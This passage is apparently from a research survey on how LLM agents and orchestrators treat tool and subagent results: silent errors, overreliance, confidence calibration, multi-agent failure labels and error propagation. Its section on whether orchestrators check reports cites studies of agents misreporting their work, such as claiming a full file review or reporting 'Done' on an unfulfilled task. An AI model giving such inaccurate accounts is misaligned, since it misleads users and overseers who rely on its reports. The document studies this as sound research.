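The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. But when Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same family, the reasoning models reported problems 9 percentage points less often, though they changed their next action more often and recovered about equally often. These results don't necessarily conflict. Some written reasoning may help even if more of it doesn't help further, and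 Kraishan may not have counted doubts that the reasoning models left out of their visible replies.

### Correct results, wrong answers

Current models seem to ignore correct tool results fairly rarely. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 750 questions that require a tool, and the tool returns a value different from the one a model would probably remember. Seventeen of the 19 models tested called the tool and then ignored its result in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks. Two older models, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 11% and 30%. Models much more often failed to make a valid tool call at all.

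Accepting a surprising value counts as correct in this test but as a mistake in the experiments with silent errors. Making an agent less likely to accept its tools' results may therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

Misreading is more likely when the output is long or poorly organised, as in a verbose log. In *FAMA*, Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026) note that an agent may miscount items, overlook a relevant entry, choose the wrong item, copy the wrong price or date, or attach a fact to the wrong customer. They looked for these errors in customer-service tasks with four Qwen models, but the main causes of failure were breaking company policy and misunderstanding the customer. One of their optional helpers rewrote tool outputs more clearly. With Qwen3-14B, the three combinations they tried with this helper did worse than the set-up their system had recommended.

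Multi-agent systems may show a similar pattern. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 300 runs in which agents ignored or failed to share a result or other evidence, and only 14 in which they misread it.

Even an explicit error message can mislead an agent if it is vague. In an example from Saeidi and colleagues, an agent tried to send a text message and got the error "sender or receiver does not exist". It asked the user to confirm the recipient's name, which was correct, and later tried the recipient's phone number and email address. It never asked about the sender, whose name it had entered as "user". In a second attempt, with added planning and checking, the agent asked for both names and the message went through.

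### The tool, the format or the reader?

The silent errors in these experiments were deliberate, but real tools produce them too. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited ToolUniverse, a collection of software that connects agents to scientific databases. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases on 15 databases and similar resources. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the *wrappers*, the code that connects those interfaces to an agent. At most 11 came from the underlying resource or from the agent's reading of the result.

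For example, AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows on its website how likely each peptide is to kill microbes, but its programming interface leaves this out. The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, drops the field showing which laboratory reports count towards a variant's overall classification. In one of the few misreadings, the agent described a logarithmic statistical score as a general measure of confidence.

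The audit shows that silent failures exist in tools that scientists use, but not how common they are. The researchers tested cases where the documentation had already suggested a fault, and they warn that the proportions aren't representative, so the 46% figure is not a general failure rate for scientific tools. They also found those cases largely by comparing websites, interfaces and wrappers, which is bound to turn up more faults in those places than in how an agent reads the results.

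Some apparent tool errors start with a mistake in the request. In *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), Xiong, Wang and colleagues inserted mistakes into agents' tool calls and measured how many tasks the agents still completed. Calling the wrong tool barely lowered Qwen2.5-72B's completion rate, because the model usually recovered. A wrong input value lowered the rate by 13 percentage points, nearly as large a drop as for the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B. If a valid request specifies the wrong year, the tool will return a normal-looking answer for that year.

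The experiment by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much of the loss after a tool fails comes from the format of the result and how much from the agent reading it. On average, the ten models solved about 79% of tasks with the correct value, 54% after an obvious failure and 33% after a silent error. So about 21 of the 46 percentage points lost come from the lack of any sign of failure. The other 25 were lost even when the failure was obvious, and most of those are probably due to the agent, because calling the tool again could have recovered the value. If the tool kept returning the wrong value, less of the loss would be due to the agent.

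A developer who can't repair the tool or replace the model may still be able to change the format of the tool's results. A wrapper that receives the first 1,000 of 10,000 records could state both numbers instead of returning only the list. In the experiment that changed only what came back, agents answered correctly in 60.5% of runs after an explicit refusal and 42.0% after partial data, so they did better with no data than with half of it. The alternative routes built into each task must have helped, since an agent that knew it had no data could try them. But a wrapper can report only the problems it can detect. It can count missing records, but it is no better able than the agent to detect that a database has listed an article about stocks under cats.

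## Do orchestrators trust their tools and subagents too much?

An orchestrator often can't tell whether a specialist's result is right, but it still has to decide whether to use it. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer. The orchestrator's own view is right 70% of the time, the specialist is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. That gives four possibilities:

| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong |
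|---|---|---|
| **Orchestrator right** | 63% | 7% |
| **Orchestrator wrong** | 27% | 3% |

The orchestrator and the specialist disagree on 34% of questions, and the specialist is right in 79% of those cases (0.27/0.34). The orchestrator should therefore follow the specialist when they disagree, even though this will be a mistake about one time in five.

Misjudging a component's reliability creates errors even if neither component has changed. If the specialist is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.18/0.46, or 39%. An orchestrator that still believes the 90% figure and follows the specialist will get 40% of questions wrong, compared with 30% if it had relied on its own view. Ignoring a specialist that is right 90% of the time is a worse mistake here, because the orchestrator gets 30% wrong instead of 10%.

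Independence is a strong assumption when both components run the same model. In the extreme case, the orchestrator would also get wrong every question that the 90% specialist gets wrong. The specialist would then be right whenever the two disagreed, but when they agreed, their answer would be correct 87.5% of the time instead of 95%.

The 90% is also only an average. A specialist may be nearly perfect on old facts and poor on new ones, in which case an orchestrator that relied on it less for new facts could do better than one that always followed it.

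### False results that agents could have corrected

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models false results from three specialists: a web search, a subagent that summarised documents, and a code runner that did arithmetic. They also asked the models the same questions without a specialist, to count how often a model used a false result even though it could answer correctly by itself.

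| Specialist | False result used | False result used when the model was right without help |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Subagent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code runner | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Most of the 14 models were small or mid-sized. In a smaller search test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, each model used the false answer about half the time. On questions they could answer without searching, they used it 33% to 40% of the time.

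The search figures overstate how gullible the agents were. The researchers rewrote every relevant search result to remove the correct answer, so a second search only confirmed the false one. If several pages agree on who is chancellor of Germany, an agent has good reason to trust them over its memory. That reason doesn't apply when the pages give an answer that belongs to a different question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, but agents still used such answers in 12.6% of runs.

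Some models also accept false outputs from a code runner on arithmetic they can do themselves. GPT-5.4-nano solved 94% of the problems without the code runner, but it used 60% of the false outputs on problems it could solve. Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, did so only 5% of the time. Six models used a false output 40.2% of the time when it came from the code runner, but only 1.8% of the time when it came in the user's message. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, including whether the model had a tool to call, but the models could clearly reject these numbers.

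The 40.1% for subagents probably understates the problem, because an orchestrator writing a summary may leave out the false claim by chance. In another test, the agents answered questions about long documents with the help of a subagent's reading report. They used the report's false claim 94.7% of the time.

Agents sometimes used a result they had just questioned. When two Qwen reasoning models gave the false value in the arithmetic runs, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of answers with a false result included a warning to the user. If a subagent's answer leaves out the warning, the orchestrator won't learn about the doubt.

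### Do stronger models trust their tools more?

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) reports that agents do trust their tools too much. Agents built on four sizes of Qwen2.5 sorted research papers into 40 subject areas. They could read each paper's title and abstract and consult a graph neural network, a program that classifies papers partly by their citation links. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, could hardly use the tool. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers matched the tool's 60% of the time, the 3-billion model's 97%, and the 7-billion model's 98%.

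The agents could also request a score designed to show when the classifier was likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases, the largest model made a single call, read the label and stopped. It isn't clear how much the score would have helped, because the researchers left it out when they later tested signals for deciding when to trust the tool.

Copying the tool was still better than ignoring it. Wang and Vemuri divided the papers into three groups by how many of each paper's neighbours in the citation network shared its subject. The classifier was right on 30%, 44% and 71% of papers in these groups, while the 7-billion-parameter model without tools was right on 16%, 20% and 42%. By the reasoning of the yes-or-no example, a model with no further information should have followed the classifier in all three groups.

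The researchers measure how much accuracy the agent loses by copying, comparing it with an ideal chooser that takes the right answer whenever any of three systems has it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this chooser beat the agent by 12 to 22 percentage points. But the chooser knows the answers in advance, and one of its three systems was a separate agent that could look up the subjects of neighbouring papers, which the agent with the classifier couldn't do. When the researchers tried a simple rule for switching between systems, overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. They estimate that even the best rule using the signals they tried would recover at most a third of the gap.

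Two other models followed the classifier less and did worse. Mistral-7B agreed with it 53% of the time and was 32% accurate, while OLMo-2-7B agreed with it 60% of the time and was 36% accurate. Both would have made fewer errors by always copying the classifier, which was 49% accurate on its own.

The claim that more capable models trust their tools more rests mainly on a comparison of 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models from one old family. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally used false results less often, though not with every tool. Current evidence doesn't support the claim as a general rule.

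### Confidence after a search

An orchestrator that can't check a result might rely on the specialist's confidence. *SMARTCAL* (Shen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were usually too confident in their choice of tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the kind of tool affects a model's confidence in its answers.

They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on factual questions, where the tool was a search engine, and on mathematics problems, where it was a Python interpreter. The model worked without the tool, with instructions to use it, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for solving tasks with the tool. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong.

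| Test | Tool | Without tool | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and code lowered it. But even with code and training, its confidence in wrong answers was still nearly 90%.

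Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from feedback. Faulty code often stops with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, even if the pages only share words with the question and don't answer it. The model may then become more confident just because it has searched. This fits the earlier finding that agents react far more to error messages than to altered values, but Xuan and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly. They also tested each tool on a different kind of question, so some of the difference may come from comparing factual questions with mathematics. On AIME 2024, the instruction to use code cut accuracy from 12.2% to 4.4%, and a model may become less confident because it is struggling with its tool.

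The measure also leaves out correct answers. On Natural Questions, search and training raised accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy probably shrank. Confidence in wrong answers still matters most when an orchestrator has to catch them.

To improve calibration, the researchers changed the training reward. If $q$ is the stated confidence, the model receives

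$$1+\beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) \text{ for a right answer,} \qquad -\beta_2 q^2 \text{ for a wrong one,}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of confidence. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. Under an earlier rule, a right answer with no confidence and a wrong answer with no confidence both earned 0, which left the model with too little reason to try. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 22.3% under that rule. With the new one it was 45.5%, slightly above the 43.1% from ordinary training.

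They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. On Natural Questions, this error fell from 0.53 to 0.30 for the same model. On a set of factual questions not used in training, it fell from 0.61 to 0.19. The improvement also carried over from a stored copy of Wikipedia to live web search. For mathematics, they trained a model again with the code runner, so those results show that the method works there but not that the learned skill transfers. The error fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the much harder AIME 2024. All the models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

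The move to live search also shows that a model's confidence can depend little on how good its tool is. Without the new reward, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 34.8% of the new factual questions correctly with the Wikipedia copy and 76.2% with live search. If it was overconfident throughout, the calibration errors imply that its average confidence was about 96% with the Wikipedia copy and 97% with live search. The other two models' confidence rose more, but by less than their accuracy.

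### Do orchestrators check?

Misplaced trust would do less harm if orchestrators checked results before using them. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, tested whether agents check tool results when checking is optional. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 31 mathematics problems and falsified one tool result per run. In two set-ups, the agent could ask for a check, either by a fresh copy of the model or by a different calculation. In another, the harness required the agent to review its work before submitting.

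| Checking | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None provided | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Optional, by a fresh copy | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional, by another calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| Required review | 100% | 100% |

The agents used the optional checks in only 26 of 109 runs, but they got the right answer in 25 of those. They may have called for a check mainly when the error was easy to see, so the success rate might be lower if they always used the checks. The required review led each model to challenge a correct result in one of 31 runs, but it did not lower accuracy.

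A required review is unlikely to work this well in general. The models could solve most of these problems without the tool, and calling it again returned the correct value. In the longer tasks described in the previous section, instructions to check results helped much less.

A subagent's work is harder to check than a calculation because the orchestrator usually sees only a report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code to the wrong place and reported "Done" without having fulfilled the user's request. Most of the evidence in such a report can be genuine without supporting its main claim.

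Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agents and any subagents failed to open every file. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the final answer either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. In a separate test, six of the models covered more files when told to delegate, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading. Single agents also made false claims, so delegation isn't the cause. But the orchestrators had the list of files and could have asked their subagents which ones they had read. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

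An orchestrator sometimes already has the evidence it needs to catch an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs several specialists, and found unused evidence against the error in 90% of them. The analysis covers only failures, and such evidence is easier to recognise afterwards. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, a security benchmark by Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), orchestrators acted on a subagent's risky advice in 72% of the cases where another subagent had contradicted it.

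### Correct results that agents reject

Agents can also trust their specialists too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) used a language model to examine more than 32,000 attempts to solve mathematics problems with tools. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict between the agent's reasoning and the tool's output, and in more than half of the conflicts the agent followed its own reasoning. Some of those outputs may have been wrong, for example because the agent had written faulty code, so the agent may have been right to reject them.

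Agents that answer questions about images also seem fairly independent of their tools. *ToolGate* (2026) looked at 309 cases in which an agent had the right answer before a tool returned a false result. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them, or 13.9%. This figure is rough, because a language model judged which results were false and two rounds of its judgements differed on 35% of the cases, but it is far below the 56.4% for web search in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. In rare cases, orchestrators in the delegation experiments rejected correct answers from subagents.

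### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong places?

Telling these two faults apart requires knowing whether the model or the tool was right in each conflict. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) used 542 factual questions, recording each model's answer from memory before showing the model a correct or an incorrect tool result. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed a correct tool in 86% to 93% of the cases where their own answer was wrong. They kept their own answer in only 7% to 17% of the cases where it was right and the tool was wrong. None of the 120 answers that the researchers checked by hand mentioned the conflict.

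Always following the tool can be a reasonable policy for these models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could answer only about 30% of the questions without the tool, so following any tool that was right more often than that would usually improve its accuracy. Its weakness is that it followed the tool almost as often on the questions it could answer alone.

Varlamov and colleagues also measured the cost of making models more sceptical. They trained Mistral-7B to resist false results, and it kept its correct answers 41.8 percentage points more often. But it also followed correct tools 27.6 points less often. Whether this helps depends on the tool. Applied to the yes-or-no example, with an orchestrator that is right 70% of the time and a specialist that is right 90% of the time, the change in accuracy would be

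$$0.07 \times 41.8 - 0.27 \times 27.6 \approx -4.5 \text{ points}$$

With a specialist that is right only 60% of the time, the same training would add about 6.7 points. The training worked better on Gemma-2-9B, which kept its correct answers 17 points more often and followed correct tools 5.6 points more often. So models can learn to judge better when to trust a tool, though they didn't do so reliably. Most of the methods also made models less likely to decline to answer after a tool error or when a question had no answer.

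The most direct evidence on whether models weigh reliability comes from Yang and colleagues, who labeled false search results with reliability scores and told six models to take the labels into account. The models used the false answer 73.7% of the time when the score was 0.95 and 71.5% of the time when it was 0.10. The pages agreed with each other, so the models may have had little other evidence, but they could still have expressed doubt or answered from memory.

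Agents respond to some signs of error. Across all 14 models, they accepted 68.0% of plausible false answers, but only 36.9% of answers with an invented name or an absurd number. But many false results are plausible, and a plausible result can come from a poor source. The main fault is therefore that agents' trust doesn't match the specialist's reliability, so they trust poor specialists too much and trust good ones too little when they overrule them.

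## Where do errors start, and how far do they spread?

Experiments that plant one kind of mistake can show how agents react to it, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. To find that out, several groups have read the logs of systems that split work between agents and labelled what went wrong. Others have tracked a planted error from agent to agent to see how much of it reaches the final answer.

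### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a set of failure labels called MAST, which later studies have built on. Six experts read 150 logs from five systems, without fixing categories in advance, until they found no new kinds of failure. The logs averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Three annotators then labelled 15 of the logs independently, in rounds of five, and revised the definitions wherever they disagreed. Their final agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

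OpenAI's o1 model then applied the labels to 1,642 logs from seven systems, most of which wrote software or solved mathematics problems. Compared with the human experts, o1 found 77% of the failures, and 83% of the failures it reported were ones the experts had also marked. These are the results:

| Group | Kind of failure | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
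| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing part of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
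| | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they describe the labels and not the logs, and one log can have several labels.

Most of these failures don't require a second agent, since a single agent can also repeat a step, miss the point at which it should stop, or check its work badly. Even among the failures classed as misalignment between agents, the most common is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own actions. The three kinds that most clearly involve a message between agents (not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information) make up just under 10% of the labels in total.

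In one of these cases, a supervisor had to log in to a phone service through a subagent. The subagent had the required username format but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't request it. After repeated failed logins, the task failed. Cemri and colleagues warn that such cases are hard to classify, because missing information looks much the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it or the system dropped it from the context.

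The shares also depend on the mix of systems and models. MetaGPT and ChatDev are systems that imitate a software company. When both used GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that ChatDev did better on verification because it has separate testing and review phases. The workflow therefore affected where failures occurred.

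The number of labels per log also depended heavily on the model. In these two systems, CodeLlama-7B averaged 6.9 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B averaged 2.5. All the models in the dataset are old by the standards of December 2026, so the table is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it happens now.

### Why failed runs can't show what splitting did

Labelled failures from a split system can't show whether splitting the work caused them, even if every label is correct. That requires comparing the system with a single agent on the same tasks. If a split system repeats steps in half of its failed runs, the cause could be the split, a weak model or a long task.

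The same errors also occur in successful runs. In a small sample of programming tasks from the MAST study, the successful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT averaged about 1.0 and 1.1 error labels each, while their failed runs averaged about 1.35 and 1.34. ChatDev checked its work incorrectly in 20% of its successful runs and 25% of its failed ones, so finding that error in a failed run does little to explain why the run failed.

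*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examined this on a larger scale, using logs that are mostly debates between several agents. The cases mentioned earlier, in which agents ignored, failed to share or misread evidence, occurred in fewer than 10% of its 3,211 failed debates. The researchers also labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91% of them. The next table shows how common some kinds of error were in successful and failed debates on the same datasets.

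| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or misunderstanding the task | 35% | 35% |
| Poor use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early or on poor grounds | 51% | 93% |
| Failing to correct an error | 37% | 94% |

The researchers conclude that failed debates differ mainly in whether the agents recover from their mistakes. That is plausible, but the difference is smaller than the table suggests. Almost by definition, a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct an error. Also, the model that labelled the failed debates knew that they had failed and had to explain why, while the one that labelled the successful debates didn't know the outcome. Some kinds of communication error appeared more often in the successful debates (34.6%, compared with 18.4%), which the researchers attribute partly to this difference in labelling.

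Changing one part of a system at a time gives better evidence about causes. When the researchers gave agents retrieved evidence on two sets of multi-hop questions, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Adding a hierarchy made agents switch back and forth between answers less often, but it didn't reduce failures overall.

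Cemri and colleagues also changed ChatDev's workflow so that work ended only when the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that it had dealt with every review. On 32 programming tasks, the success rate rose from 25.0% (8 tasks) to 40.6% (13 tasks). With so few tasks, chance could account for much of the increase. These experiments still compare one multi-agent design with another, not with a single agent.

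Comparing answers before and after the debates shows that discussion can correct errors on one task and introduce them on another. Across all the non-programming datasets, discussion corrected 34% of the cases in which most agents had started with a wrong answer and spoiled 9% of those in which most had started with the right one. On medical questions, it corrected 61% of the wrong majorities. On ethics questions, it corrected only 11% of the wrong majorities and spoiled 17% of the right ones, so the agents would have done better to vote at the start.

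### Finding the step that went wrong

A developer with a failed run usually wants to know which step to fix. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a model can identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from a log. The model receives either the whole log at once or one step at a time. The benchmark is designed around a single decisive step, although many failed runs contain several related errors.

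*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) used TRAIL, a benchmark of logs in which annotators have marked every error. A model has to name both the kind of error and the exact place where it first appears. The best scores in the paper's main comparison were 15% on logs from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 2% on logs from SWE-Bench, where agents repair software. Both came from Gemini 2.5 Pro using the paper's method, and without it the same model scored 14% and 1%. Newer models may do better, but these scores give little reason to trust a model's diagnosis of such logs.

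EDGE uses the fact that some errors tend to lead to others. It has three stages:

1. It counts, across many annotated logs, which kinds of error usually come before others and make them more likely.
2. It tests some of these links by rewriting a step to remove the earlier error. The model then continues from there, with all tool outputs kept as they were. If the later error becomes less common, EDGE treats the link as causal.
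3. A model reads a new log and lists the errors it finds. It then looks again for errors that usually follow from those.

For example, correcting formatting errors reduced later failures to keep track of the context. Information about such links helped models identify the kinds of error more than their locations. On the GAIA logs, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for identifying the kinds of error from 33.5 to 42.1 out of 100, but the model's accuracy in locating errors fell from 35.7% to 30.2%.

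Hou and colleagues also asked models to reproduce the labels on 393 MAST logs by saying whether each of 13 kinds of failure was present. Always answering "no" would have given the right answer 69.5% of the time, and no model in the main comparison did better, with or without EDGE. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most labels are absent from most logs, but the best model also scored only 41.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding labels and avoiding false ones, so a list of definitions is clearly not enough to label these logs reliably.

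A log records only what happened, so finding out whether the task would have succeeded if one step had gone differently requires another run.

### Following one error through the system

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure the spread of errors by running the same task twice. Their method, REPA, works as follows:

1. The system performs a task normally. It then performs it again after the researchers have planted an error in the input of one agent or in the input that several agents share.
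2. A separate model compares the two runs. For each agent, it scores how much the input changed and how much the output changed, from 0 to 1.
3. From many such pairs, the researchers estimate how strongly each agent's output responds to a change in its input. They also estimate how changes in earlier agents' messages combine in the input of a later one.
4. They combine these responses along the workflow. Given only the size of the planted change, they can then predict how much the final answer will change in a new run.

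A version with one number per agent shows how the last step works. Suppose three agents work in a chain, and their responses are 0.9, 0.5 and 1.2. The first passes on most of the disturbance, the second halves it and the third enlarges it by a fifth. The share that reaches the end is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.54$$

Without the second agent, the error would end up at $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$ times its original size, twice as much. Where the error enters also matters. An error that first appears in the third agent's input skips the second agent, so it grows to 1.2 times its original size.

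An extra connection can weaken this protection. Suppose the third agent also reads the first agent's output and gives both messages equal weight. The disturbance in its input is then $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.675$, and its output changes by $1.2 \times 0.675 = 0.81$. The new connection may supply useful details, but it also lets part of the error bypass the agent that was reducing it.

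REPA replaces each of these numbers with a four-by-four matrix, because it tracks four kinds of error: factual mistakes, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. One kind can turn into another, as when a wrong fact in the input leads to an irrelevant answer. The method then adds up the effects of every route through the system. If $W$ contains the responses along each single connection, the sum over all routes is

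$$S = I + W + W^2 + \dots + W^L$$

where $I$ stands for routes with no further connection, $W^2$ for routes with two, and $L$ is the length of the longest route. REPA treats repeated calls to the same agent as separate points in the workflow, so even a feedback loop has a finite number of routes.

A result of 0.54 measures how much the content changed, not the probability of a wrong answer. A large change may leave the answer correct, and if the original run was wrong, the change could be an improvement.

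### How far the planted errors went

Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models, with 14, 9 and 122 billion parameters, in six kinds of workflow. Most of the experiments used HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. Planting a factual error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when the error was in only one agent's input.

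This is fairly encouraging for split systems, because the other agents could often make up for one agent's bad information. But they were much less likely to do so when they all relied on the same false source. The damage from a shared error varied with the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a "mesh" with many connections between agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback.

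REPA predicted fairly well which conditions would produce the largest changes. The rank correlation between its predicted order and the real one averaged 0.84 over the three models, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. A direct regression, which relates the planted change to the final one while ignoring the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

It was much worse at predicting how large the changes would be. Its average error was 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale, barely better than the direct regression's 0.25. In another test on ten subject areas, the rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average errors from 0.02 to 0.49. A developer could therefore use REPA to decide which part of a system to examine first, but not to estimate how much harm an error will do.

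The paired runs also helped find a broken agent. The researchers disabled one agent, then looked for the one whose output had deteriorated more than problems in earlier agents could account for. This identified the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest change. This was far better than reading logs, but the task was also far easier, because the disabled agent produced an obvious placeholder instead of real work and the researchers had a healthy run for comparison. A developer investigating an ordinary failure often has neither advantage.

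Yu and colleagues then used REPA to choose the agent that additional evidence would help most. They retrieved relevant passages for each question and gave them only to that agent. With no planted errors, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over the same system without the passages, and used 16% more tokens.

Much of that gain probably came from the passages themselves. A better test of the placement is a comparison with giving the same passages to the agents at the start of the workflow. REPA's choice was more accurate than that with all three models and used fewer tokens. Giving the passages to every agent used about 1.7 to 1.8 times as many tokens as giving them only to the chosen one, and was 2 points more accurate with the 9-billion-parameter model, clearly more accurate with the 14-billion-parameter model, and 4 points less accurate with the largest. The comparison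 didn't test giving the passages to a randomly chosen agent, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on REPA's choice.

All of this evidence comes from Qwen models that answered questions, and from errors that the researchers planted. Errors that agents make themselves may be harder for other agents to notice, especially if they all run the same model and share its misconceptions. The model that compared the runs to produce the scores behind the predictions received information about the planted error, along with an instruction to ignore it. If it didn't fully ignore this information, the scores may reflect it as well as what had changed between the runs.

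### Agents that correct errors and agents that add them

REPA measures how far a change spreads, but an agent can also correct a wrong message or turn a correct message into a wrong answer. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that allows for both. After a run, the model estimates the risk that each agent's answer is wrong. For every message, it learns two effects on the receiver's risk, one for when the sender was right and one for when the sender was wrong.

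The model doesn't know which case applies, so it weights the two effects by the sender's estimated risk of error, $r$. For a receiver with one sender,

$$\text{log-odds of an error} = b + (1-r)\,\delta_{\text{right}} + r\,\delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $b$ comes from the receiver's own signs of uncertainty, and the two values of $\delta$ depend on the text of the exchange. An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose $b = -1$, which alone would mean a 27% risk of error. The sender has a 40% risk, and $\delta_{\text{right}} = -0.5$. If the receiver seems to have copied the message, $\delta_{\text{wrong}}$ might be 1.5, which raises the receiver's risk to 33%. If it seems to have found and corrected a mistake, $\delta_{\text{wrong}}$ might be −1, and the risk falls to 15%.

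Ganguly and colleagues tested the method on four-agent systems running Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Including the exchange with earlier agents raised this probability by about 0.05 on average, compared with reading only the receiver's text.

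In chains of agents, errors from earlier in the chain also mattered, but only slightly. Carrying the estimated risk along the whole chain raised the average from 0.631 to 0.655, so predictions were still weak. An older method, in which a riskier sender can never lower the receiver's risk, often did better with the largest model in these chains. The results support looking at how agents use each other's messages, but they don't show that modeling separate effects for right and wrong senders is always worth the added complexity. These effects are only statistical associations, so a negative $\delta_{\text{wrong}}$ doesn't prove that the receiver corrected anything.

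A chain can also make an answer better supported in one respect and less accurate in another. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers broke each answer into individual claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported them, using a list of reference facts and a language model's judgement.

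In chains of three agents, the average score for unsupported content fell by about a third, from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. Later agents may have removed true statements along with doubtful ones, or rewritten them less accurately. The scoring could also contribute, because it depends partly on how closely a claim resembles one in a list of reference facts. A true claim that isn't on the list scores as poorly supported, so an agent can improve the score by leaving it out.

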